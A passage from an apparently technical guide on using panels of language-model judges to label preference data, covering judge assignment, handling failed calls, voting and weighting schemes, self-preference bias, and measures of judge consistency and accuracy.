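The random and rotating formulas differ by $\sigma_b^2/(nB)$, which comes entirely from the variance of the offsets. Offsets cancel within a group judged by one model, so preference labels made that way don't benefit from rotating judges. The 35% reduction for Qwen would apply only if the developer compared scores across groups, for instance to filter prompts by their average score.

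Rotation's advantage over the full panel doesn't directly apply to labelling response groups either. It comes from $\sigma_\beta^2$, the variation between one model's answers to the same question. That variation is noise in a benchmark average, but in a response group it is the difference in quality that the label is supposed to capture. A developer therefore can't use the formula to decide whether five labels on one group are better than one label on each of five groups. A panel does still cover fewer groups for the same number of calls. *TaP* has at least five models label every pair and averages their scores over both orders of the responses, so each pair takes at least ten calls.

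The target also differs. Zhu and colleagues measured error against the average of their own five judges, so a design that samples all five evenly is bound to do well on this measure. They did not compare the judges' scores with people's preferences.

The size of the offsets also depends on the judges and the task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, under many combinations of prompt and scale. On a seven-point scale, the judges' averages differed from human ratings by 0.07 points for sentence sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so rotating judges would correct little in those cases.

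The same judges differed more on borderline cases. In their second task, they marked answers to 600 hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in view. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but on the 47 most ambiguous questions, changing only the judge changed the verdict 36.5% of the time. On another 124 questions where at least 90% of the judging set-ups agreed, every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a correct answer marked wrong, and every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong answer marked correct. Response groups often contain several acceptable answers, so labelling preferences is probably often more like judging the ambiguous questions than the clear ones.

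### Whose tastes the dataset represents

Rotation still controls how many groups each judge labels, and therefore how much each judge's preferences affect the labels. Suppose one of five judges picks the longer response in 80% of pairs and each of the others does so in 55%. If each judge labels an equal share of the groups, together they pick the longer response in 60% of pairs. A fixed judge would pick it in either 80% or 55%, depending on which judge the developer chose.

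Random assignment gives nearly equal shares when the dataset is large. If each of five judges has a 20% chance of getting each of $N$ groups, a judge's share has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{N}}$$

Under random assignment, the standard deviation of a judge's share is 5.7 percentage points over 50 groups and 0.4 points over 10,000. If the judge that favours long answers gets one standard deviation more than its fair share, the labels favour the longer response in 61.4% of pairs with 50 groups and 60.1% with 10,000. Rotation would give 60% in both cases. For 10,000 groups, the choice between one judge and several matters much more than the choice between random assignment and rotation.

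Each judge's share of the groups varies more within a single topic. If the 10,000 groups cover 200 topics with 50 groups each, a given judge will label fewer than 5 or more than 15 groups in about 5% of the topics. The developer can prevent this by rotating the judges separately within each topic.

Judges' preferences differ enough for the shares to matter. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the judges favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did, and the size of the effect varied with the language and the quality being judged. Nine of twelve pairings between a judge and a related model showed self-preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that Skywork, a reward model, had no length bias, while the other three judges did. It advises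 developers to decide which biases are acceptable for their purpose, because two judges can agree with humans equally often and still have different preferences.

Balanced shares average these tastes over the dataset, but each label still reflects only the judge that produced it. Averaging also can't remove a taste that most of the pool shares. With ten judges out of twelve favouring longer responses, most pools drawn from the twelve would favour them too.

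### How to assign the judges

Clinical trials have a similar problem when assigning patients to treatments. *A guide to do randomized controlled trials in the field of otolaryngology* notes that simple randomisation can leave groups of unequal size, especially in small studies, and that assigning patients in blocks keeps the sizes equal. With five judges, each block would contain five response groups, randomly assigned one to each judge. The guide describes stratification, which balances assignment within subgroups, as unnecessary in large trials. That advice suits a developer who cares only about the whole dataset, but balance within subgroups matters when a model is trained on legal questions or Hindi prompts, because the model learns from those particular labels.

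The developer should first sort the groups by topic and source, which covers both the collection a prompt came from and the models that wrote the responses. Source matters because of self-preference. If a GPT judge happened to get most of the groups that contain GPT responses, its preference for them would affect the labels more than its overall share of the groups suggests. The developer then shuffles the groups within each combination of topic and source and assigns them to the judges in blocks.

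When there are many small combinations, the judges' total counts can become unequal. *Selecting a randomization method for a multi-center clinical trial* warns that imbalances from unfilled last blocks can add up across a trial. In an extreme case, every combination contains three groups and every rotation starts with judge 1, so judges 4 and 5 label nothing. Putting the judges in a new random order for each block avoids this. Alternatively, the rotation can continue from one combination into the next. Zhu and colleagues continued their rotation across questions, so the counts for any two judges differ by at most one over the whole dataset. In trials, small blocks can let doctors guess the next treatment and choose patients to fit it, but this problem does not arise in labelling because the script does not choose its groups.

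The assignment should be reproducible. A seeded random number generator gives the same result for the same seed and the same ordered list of groups, but inserting a group can change the judges of all the groups after it. This can be avoided with a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes PlanOut, software used at Facebook that puts the names of the experiment and the variable in front of each unit's identifier before hashing. A developer could hash the dataset's name, the word "judge" and the group's identifier, divide the result by five and use the remainder to pick the judge.

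The added text is called a salt, and using a different one for each random choice keeps the choices independent. If the developer reused the same hash to choose the test set, taking every group whose number is divisible by ten, one judge would have labelled the entire test set, because all those numbers are also divisible by five.

Hashing each group separately produces a random-judge design, in which the judges get slightly uneven shares of the groups. For exact rotation, the developer can sort the groups in each combination by hash and assign the judges in turn down the sorted list. New groups would change the order, so the developer should save each batch's assignments before labelling starts and treat later additions as a new batch.

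Each label needs a record of the judge's exact version, the prompt, the settings, the order of the responses and the raw output. Once a project changes judges, as Liu and colleagues did during the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, a field containing only "open model" no longer identifies which model made a label. A new judge should also start with a new batch, because the groups already labelled had no chance of being assigned to it.

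### What to do when a call fails

Failed calls can undo a careful assignment, because failure rates differ between judges and between prompts. Among the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, the share of verdicts that could be read from the output ranged from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models made 52,500 judgements, of which 5.8% were unreadable. The smallest model failed on 23% of its judgements and produced more than half of all failures.

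Suppose one of five judges fails on 23% of its 2,000 groups and the developer gives those 460 groups to the other four. Its share of the dataset drops from 20% to 15.4%, and each of the others rises to about 21.2%. If the failures are concentrated in one topic, the judge may label none of that topic's groups. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports such a case, in which the judge, Claude, declined to score two of the six safety questions whatever the response was. The safety average came from the other four questions, and the original report did not mention the gap.

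*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to changes in prompt wording, separates refusals, which the provider flags, from malformed outputs, which the parser can't read. The two need different treatment in labelling. A malformed output is worth retrying with the same judge, up to a limit set in advance, but a refusal is likely to recur. If a trial run shows that a judge refuses a certain topic, the developer can remove that judge from the pool for every group on the topic before assigning judges. The topic then has four judges instead of five, but which groups remain doesn't depend on which calls fail.

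To handle the failures that remain, the developer can draw a backup judge for each group in advance, using a different salt, and record both the original and the backup. Comparisons between judges should start from the groups originally assigned to each judge and report how many it failed to label. *JudgeSense* points out that comparing only the completed labels would compare the judges on different subsets of items.

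A failed call should never produce a default label. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two responses was better. When the parser could not read a first verdict, the program recorded "A". Accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. The program had not saved the raw outputs, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from correcting false "A" verdicts.

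### The case for a fixed judge

A fixed judge applies one known standard to every group, and it can be the best judge available. Random and rotating designs give the dataset roughly the average accuracy of the pool. On PRIMEAPE, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human choice, which could be a tie, in 68.8% of judgements. The five best judges averaged 63.6% and all twelve averaged 50.8%, barely more than the 47.7% that a judge would get by always answering "tie". Balancing the judges' preferences therefore lowers accuracy compared with using the best judge alone, and lowers it substantially if the pool contains weak judges.

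A fixed judge is also easier to audit. Suppose people check 500 groups it labelled and agree with it on 70% of them. The standard error of that agreement rate is about 2 points. If five judges split the 500 groups evenly, the agreement rate for the whole dataset is just as precise, but each judge's rate is based on only 100 groups and has a standard error of 4.6 points. Auditing every judge as precisely as the fixed one would take 2,500 checks.

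*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as coming from one preference probability, which may differ from people's, and uses human labels to correct the bias. Labels from a pool of randomly assigned judges also have such a probability, which is the average over the judges. But this average changes whenever a judge joins or leaves the pool, so the correction has to be estimated again.

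Labels from a fixed judge also stay comparable over time if the developer keeps the same version. In the preference data for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, one version of Qwen3-235B rated 6,235,908 responses on four aspects each. The judge produced a single digit from 1 to 5 with no random sampling, and the pipeline then averaged the five digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gave 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the score was 4.4. Because anyone can download the judge's weights, another team could extend the dataset years later with the same model and prompts. This is no longer possible with a pool that includes commercial models once a provider withdraws one of them.

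Keeping the old judge can be better than upgrading partway through a dataset. When Yang and colleagues replaced a Qwen3 judge of 1.7 billion parameters with one of 32 billion, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. If each judge labelled half of a dataset, the two halves would follow different standards, and the new judge's labels would not be better on every kind of prompt.

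The design's weak point is the choice of judge. In the toxicity tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten judges under four combinations of prompt and scale and ninth under two others, so someone comparing judges under a single set-up could have picked or rejected it by luck. A good benchmark score does not guarantee useful labels either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a pipeline for generating preference data, reports that a Skywork reward model beat the pipeline's prompted judges on RewardBench 2, a standard test. In early experiments, however, models fine-tuned on the reward model's scores were significantly worse, so the team used Qwen3-235B throughout.

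A developer with a fixed judge can still use other models to check it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* rebuilt its test-set preference pairs from the labels of three extra judges, and 94.9% of the pairs kept their direction. Its criteria were concrete, such as whether the retrieved text supported an answer. The choice of judge will probably matter more for qualities like style or helpfulness.

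## Choosing the pool and deciding whether to vote

Since random-judge labels have roughly the pool's average accuracy, the effect of adding a judge is easy to calculate. If $K$ judges have an average accuracy of $m$ and the developer adds one with accuracy $a$, the average becomes

$$m' = m + \frac{a-m}{K+1}$$

If one judge is picked at random for each label, adding a judge that is right 60% of the time to four that are right 70% of the time lowers the expected accuracy from 70% to 68%. If all five vote on every label, the four better judges can outvote the weaker one, but the extra calls add little accuracy if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

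### How often judges make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as right if it matched their most common answer.

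On MNLI, the judges' error rates ranged from 28.2% for Qwen3-32B to 35.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The mean was 32.5%, so a judge drawn at random for each item would be right about 67.5% of the time. The majority vote of all nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and Qwen3-32B alone was right on 71.8%. Voting was therefore 4.5 points more accurate than a random draw, but only 0.2 points more accurate than Qwen3-32B, and it took nine calls per item instead of one.

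A developer can find the best judge only by checking the candidates against correct answers, and the result depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on SNLI, while Qwen scored highest on MNLI. Qwen's lead of 1.7 points over the runner-up, Llama 4 Maverick, could be luck, because each accuracy on MNLI has a standard error of about 1.4 points even with 1,000 items.

Kohli measures the overlap in the judges' mistakes as an effective number of judges. Each judge has a list of 1,000 entries, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' lists. The effective number is

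$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\bar\phi}$$

This is the same correction for clustered data that applies to pairs from one response group. Nine judges with independent errors would count as nine, and nine that always erred together would count as one. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding judges with the same average correlation can never raise the number of effective votes above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. Panels of five already averaged 1.96. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three datasets and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the judges' combined answers with the full distribution of the 100 human answers. The 32 judges matched that distribution about as closely as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would.

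Kohli advises caution when the effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. Whether a panel meets that threshold depends partly on its size. At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of three passes with a ratio of 0.56, while a panel of four fails with 0.46. The average correlation is a better guide for comparing panels of different sizes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (91%). When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses shared errors on factual claims, where several judges can miss the same false statement. It sends risky approvals to a further check against evidence instead of trusting the panel's agreement.

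Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors were only 0.05 more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined two families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60, while Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.16. Kohli also tested a panel of the most accurate judge from each family. Those seven judges had an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven, because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

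Changing the prompt didn't help either. Rewording it left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94.

These tasks differ from preference labelling, and people disagree on many of the items. But Kohli found a similar overlap on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the dataset supplies the correct answer. The nine judges counted as 1.99 independent judges there, even though their combined vote was right on 92.7% of items.

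### When a vote beats the best judge

A vote can lose to its best member even when errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are right 65% of the time. The majority is right if the best judge is right and at least one other agrees, or if the best judge is wrong and both others are right:

$$0.8\,(1 - 0.35^2) + 0.2\,(0.65^2) \approx 0.787$$

So the vote is right slightly less often than the best judge alone. If all three judges were right 70% of the time, the vote would be right 78.4% of the time. Voting helps most when the judges are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

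The original case for panels used judges of roughly equal quality. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaced GPT-4 with a panel of three cheaper models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. On three question-answering datasets, where the judge checks an answer against a reference, the panel agreed with human graders more often than GPT-4 did. On Natural Questions, one of the three, the panel's agreement beyond chance was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4. Part of that gap came from the prompt, because telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its figure to 0.725.

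Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues also report each judge's results. The panel narrowly beat its best member on two of the three datasets (0.763 to 0.749 and 0.906 to 0.902) and narrowly lost to it on the third (0.867 to 0.873). The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to people's ranking than any single member's was. The best member changed between datasets, so the panel was a sensible choice for a developer who didn't know which judge to trust. Verga and colleagues left the question of how to choose a panel's members to later work.

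Later tests have been less favourable to voting. In Kohli's data, the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points on every dataset except MNLI. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), using the median score of several judges was not clearly better than using the most accurate single judge on any of seven datasets.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight judges to predict which of two ad positions in a chatbot's answer people would prefer. When the ad was labelled "sponsored", the average judge was right 46.4% of the time, the best judge 48.1% and the vote 47.9%. Without the label, the figures were 48.7%, 50.3% and 50.4%. Voting therefore closed most or all of the gap between the average judge and the best one, but did not meaningfully beat the best.

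Most of these judges also shared a bias, so voting couldn't remove it. People liked unlabelled advertisements best when they appeared late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges preferred them after the answer had ended. Ai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on human preferences from the same benchmark. It reached 50.5% when advertisements were labelled and 55.8% when they weren't, beating every other judge and the vote. A developer with thousands of human labels may gain more by training one judge than by paying for eight.

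Panels can make verdicts slightly more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a verdict failed to reverse when two answers swapped places. Their harder test resembles a response group, because one model wrote all six answers to each question. On that test, the best of three strong judges was inconsistent on 25.0% of pairs and the panel on 24.5%. For three weaker judges, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%, so the weaker panel was much less consistent than the best strong judge.

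Having the judge first write criteria for a question and then use them for every pair was cheaper and helped more, reducing inconsistency by 16%. When copies of one model debated before deciding, inconsistency increased in three of four tests. A panel that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so none of these results show whether the labels were accurate.

Extra votes from the same judge also help little. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of their small Qwen3 judge on LLMBar from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

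The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues checked every panel of five or seven judges from a pool of 32, on the three language datasets and on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For each panel size and dataset, some panel was more accurate and more varied in its errors than the panel of top scorers. Replacing one or two of the top scorers was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so gains this small may not hold on new ones.

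Such a swap would lower the average accuracy of a random-judge pool, because each group has only one judge and no other judge can correct the replacement's mistakes. In Kohli's data, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the vote's accuracy by 1.3 points, probably because Gemini's errors overlapped so much with those of Claude and GPT-4o. The accuracy of a random draw would have stayed at 67.5%. Developers should therefore decide whether the judges will vote before choosing the pool.

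### How to combine several labels

Majority voting gives each judge the same weight and needs several labels on every group, but no human labels. When the judges return rankings, voting on each pair can create a cycle even if every judge is consistent. If three judges rank three responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by two votes to one.

Developers often average scores instead, which lets one faulty judge shift the result. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that a single corrupted judge can bias ordinary polling without limit. A fixed scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If one of five judges returns 1 instead of 10, the average falls by 1.8 points, while the median stays the same if the other four agree.

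The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each judge's reliability from the labels alone. It typically starts by treating the majority labels as correct and counting how often each judge gives each answer for each true label. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probable true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. For a choice between two responses, a judge that is right with probability $p$ on both kinds of item gets a weight of

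$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, so it can outvote two judges that are right 70% of the time, which have weights of 0.85 each.

Dawid–Skene needs groups with labels from several judges, so it cannot work on a dataset where every group has one label. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. If three judges are all biased towards long answers, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them more weight.

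A judge-aware Bradley–Terry model can use data in which no two judges have labelled the same group. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, set the probability that judge $k$ prefers a response from model $i$ to one from model $j$ at

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the overall quality of model $i$, and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. In a test with eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a sensitivity of 3.51 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had 0.046. If two models' qualities differ by 1, the first judge prefers the better model 97% of the time and the second judge prefers it 51% of the time.

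The judges can label different prompts as long as their comparisons cover the same set of models and connect them all. A random-judge dataset with responses from a dozen models fits this well. If one model wrote every response, there are no differences between models to use in estimating the judges' sensitivity.

On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, weighting ten judges in this way raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. But the method ranks the models that wrote the responses and doesn't correct the labels of individual groups. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. A high sensitivity means only that a judge follows the ranking the method has learned, so a judge that shares the pool's biases can score highly. The sensitivity estimate is more useful for finding judges that answer almost at random.

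Preference-graph methods remove cycles. For each pair, they draw an arrow from the preferred response to the other, and can weight it by the judges' margin. Suppose five judges prefer response A to B by 5 votes to 0, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2. These preferences form a cycle, and dropping the weakest arrow, from C to A, leaves the ranking A, B, C, though a ranking without cycles can still be wrong. This approach requires comparisons of most pairs in the group, and several judges to provide the margins. With a single verdict per pair, a cycle shows that something is wrong but not which verdict to drop. *ELSPR* (2025) uses such graphs to filter out cyclic preferences from the data for training judge models.

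Kohli tested three alternatives to majority voting. Two of them used the correct answers to set the judges' weights, and Kohli tested those weights on other items. The last row of the table shows a simulated majority vote among judges with the same error patterns but independent mistakes.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
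| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, about a tenth of the gap between the real vote and the simulated one, but lost 1.3 points on MNLI. Weights based on error correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat every method on three of the four datasets. A developer who has enough correct answers to set the weights could use them to find that judge.

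### Judges from the same family as a response

Self-preference is hard to measure because the responses from a judge's own family may actually be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated self-preference from response quality with a crossed design, in which every judge compares every pair. The four judges came from the open-weight families Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They compared those families' responses to 194 prompts, but no judge assessed responses it had written. Six pairs of families, two presentation orders and four judges gave 9,312 judgements.

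Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of comparisons that judge family $j$ awards to response family $c$, with ties counting as half. The obvious measure compares the share a judge gives its own family with the shares it gives the others. By that measure, Qwen favours itself by 16 points and Yi not at all. But Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, which inflates the first figure and hides Yi's preference. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the responses the same and compare the judges:

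$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's responses in 62.0% of their comparisons, while the other three judges preferred them in 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, for an average of 6.7. Familiar wording may explain part of this preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a third factor could affect both.

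Awuni and colleagues found that changing the judges changed the outcome on 18.5% of pairs. They compared a panel of one judge from each of the four families to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Family preference probably accounts for only some of these changes, since judges differ in other ways too.

A developer can avoid the family bonus by excluding judges from groups that contain a response from their own family. If one model wrote the whole group, exclusion gains nothing, because a uniform bonus applies to every response and cancels, as an offset does. If several models wrote the group, a fixed judge from one writer's family gives that writer the full advantage of 6.7 points. Drawing judges equally from four families reduces the average advantage to about 1.7 points, because the writer's own family labels only a quarter of the groups. Excluding that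 family removes the rest.

The drawback is that assignment now depends on the responses. Suppose the pool contains one GPT, one Claude and one Gemini judge. Gemini would then label every comparison between GPT and Claude responses. If it favours long answers and Claude's are longer, Claude's responses would win too often throughout the dataset, with no other judge to offset the bias. The judges would also get responses from different mixes of writers, so comparing their average habits would be unfair. A group with responses from all three families would have no eligible judge.

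These problems are smaller in a large pool. The developer can draw at random from the eligible judges, record which judges were eligible for each group, and compare two judges only on groups for which both were eligible. If a group can contain responses from four of the pool's families, the pool needs at least six families to leave two to choose from. With fewer families, it is probably better to keep every judge eligible and balance the assignment of judges within each combination of writers.

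### Admitting or dropping a judge

The developer should first have people label a random sample of a few hundred groups from the actual dataset. Before testing any judge, the developer should write down the lowest acceptable accuracy and split the sample in half, with one half for choosing judges and the other for confirming the choice. The second half is needed because the highest score among many candidates on one sample is usually partly due to luck.

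Each candidate judge then labels the pairs in the first half in both orders. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the response it prefers with probability $p$ each time, its verdict changes between the two orders with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. Awuni and colleagues use this limit to distinguish ordinary noise from position bias. Their Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so it was mostly choosing by position. A judge that changes its verdict on more than 50% of pairs should not enter the pool, though one below that limit can still have a weaker position bias.

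The next test is agreement with the human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. Comparing two judges takes a fairly large sample. With the average accuracy and error correlation that Kohli found on MNLI, exactly one of two judges would be right on about 27% of items. On 500 groups, the difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of

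$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27}{500}} \approx 0.023$$

A gap of less than about 4.5 points could therefore be chance, and with only 250 groups the figure is about 6.4 points.

For a random-judge pool, the developer should compare the candidate's accuracy with the pool's average. Adding a candidate that is 5 points less accurate than four equally accurate judges would lower the dataset's accuracy by 1 point. This loss may be acceptable if the candidate's preferences differ from those of the other judges, for instance if it is the only one that doesn't favour long answers. For a panel, the developer should check whether adding the candidate makes the vote more accurate. The candidate's accuracy and the effective number of judges can help the developer choose which combinations to try, but neither shows whether the vote improves.

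If the groups mix responses from several models, the developer should also measure the candidate judge's family lift by having judges from other families label the same pairs. A large lift is a reason to exclude the judge from groups that contain its own family's responses, or to drop it from the pool entirely if the pool is too small for that.

Deciding whether to drop a judge requires the same tests, run on a fresh sample. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's data, removing that judge alone raised the vote's accuracy, but five of those gains were below one point and could easily disappear on new items. A judge whose removal makes no difference to the results can still be dropped, because each group then needs one fewer call. If a judge performs badly on only one topic, the developer can remove it from that topic and keep it for the rest.

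## Measuring agreement when most groups have one judge

In a random-judge or rotating dataset, most groups have only one label, so the developer has nothing to compare it with. Measuring agreement requires extra labels, and the kind needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Papers on AI judges use "consistency" for at least four different quantities.

### Four meanings of consistency

| Quantity | Labels the developer compares | What lowers it |
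|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Two from the same judge, with the same prompt and the same order of responses | Random variation between calls |
| Order stability | Two from the same judge, with the responses in a different order | Random variation and position bias |
| Between-judge agreement | Two from different judges on the same group | Random variation and differences in preferences |
| Accuracy | One from a judge and one from a trusted source, usually people | Every kind of error, including errors that all the judges share |

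A judge that always picks the first response has perfect repeatability and no order stability. A judge that always picks the longer response is perfect on both measures, but if people prefer the longer response in 55% of pairs, its accuracy is 55%. Four more judges with the same bias would agree with it every time, so only a comparison with the trusted labels would reveal the problem.

Real judges can be almost this extreme. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, and had 16 of them repeat their judgements. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Qwen's rate was off by 19 percentage points. On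 JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, Qwen was right on 64.5% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but was right on 96.4%.

Scoring tasks show the same pattern. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B repeated their scores 97.3% and 92.3% of the time but agreed with people only to a limited extent. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. The judge's categories had an average agreement of 0.875 out of 1 across three runs, but its strict match with the human annotations for the Hausa stories was only 0.08.

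Poor repeatability limits accuracy. If a judge picks one of two responses with probability $p$ on every call, two calls agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. At 90% repeatability, the judge picks its usual response with probability $p \approx 0.947$, so a single label can be right at most about 95% of the time. High repeatability does not guarantee high accuracy, because the response that the judge usually picks may be the wrong one.

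### How often a rerun would give the same label

Suppose a developer discards all the labels in a random-judge dataset and runs the process again, drawing new judges. With $K$ judges in the pool, a group gets the same judge as before with probability $1/K$, and the new label then matches the old one with probability $w$, the average repeatability. Otherwise the group gets a different judge, and the labels match with probability $b$, the average between-judge agreement. The overall chance of getting the same label is therefore

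$$P(\text{same label}) = \frac{w}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)b$$

With five judges, a repeatability of 0.90 and a between-judge agreement of 0.72, this gives

$$\frac{0.90}{5} + 0.8 \times 0.72 = 0.756$$

About 24% of the labels would change, compared with 10% for a fixed judge with the same repeatability. With a pool of two judges, 19% would change, and with a very large pool, about 28% would.

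If the developer has saved the original assignments, each group can go back to the same judge, and the rate returns to 0.90. This rate measures how well someone else could reproduce the dataset from its records. The 0.756 measures how much the labels depend on which judges the groups happened to get.

Neither figure measures accuracy. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.33, any two of them would agree 72% of the time. A fixed judge that is right 60% of the time could still have a repeatability of 90%, in which case its labels would be easier to reproduce than the pool's but wrong more often.

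Between-judge agreement also depends on how different the responses are. *TaP* compared six judges on 300 randomly chosen pairs, and any two judges agreed on 90% to 96% of them, averaging 92.7%. Judges agree with themselves at least as often, on average, as with each other, so a random draw from these six would reproduce at least 92.7% of the labels. The responses came from 65 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Each judge's label also combined both orders of the responses, which removes some noise.

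Three doctoral students labelled the same pairs and agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of them. The models agreed with each other more often than the students did, but one student agreed with the models on only 74% to 80% of pairs, so high agreement among the models doesn't show that their labels are correct.

### How much verdicts change between calls

A judge can be much more repeatable on some questions than on others, and its average repeatability doesn't show this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the 50 verdicts differed from the most common one. This share, called the flip rate, averaged 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15.

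The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the repeatability in the rerun formula, which is the probability that two calls on the same question agree. Ignoring ties, that probability is $f^2 + (1-f)^2$ for a question with flip rate $f$. It is about 94% for the stable questions, 64% for the unstable ones and 79% overall.

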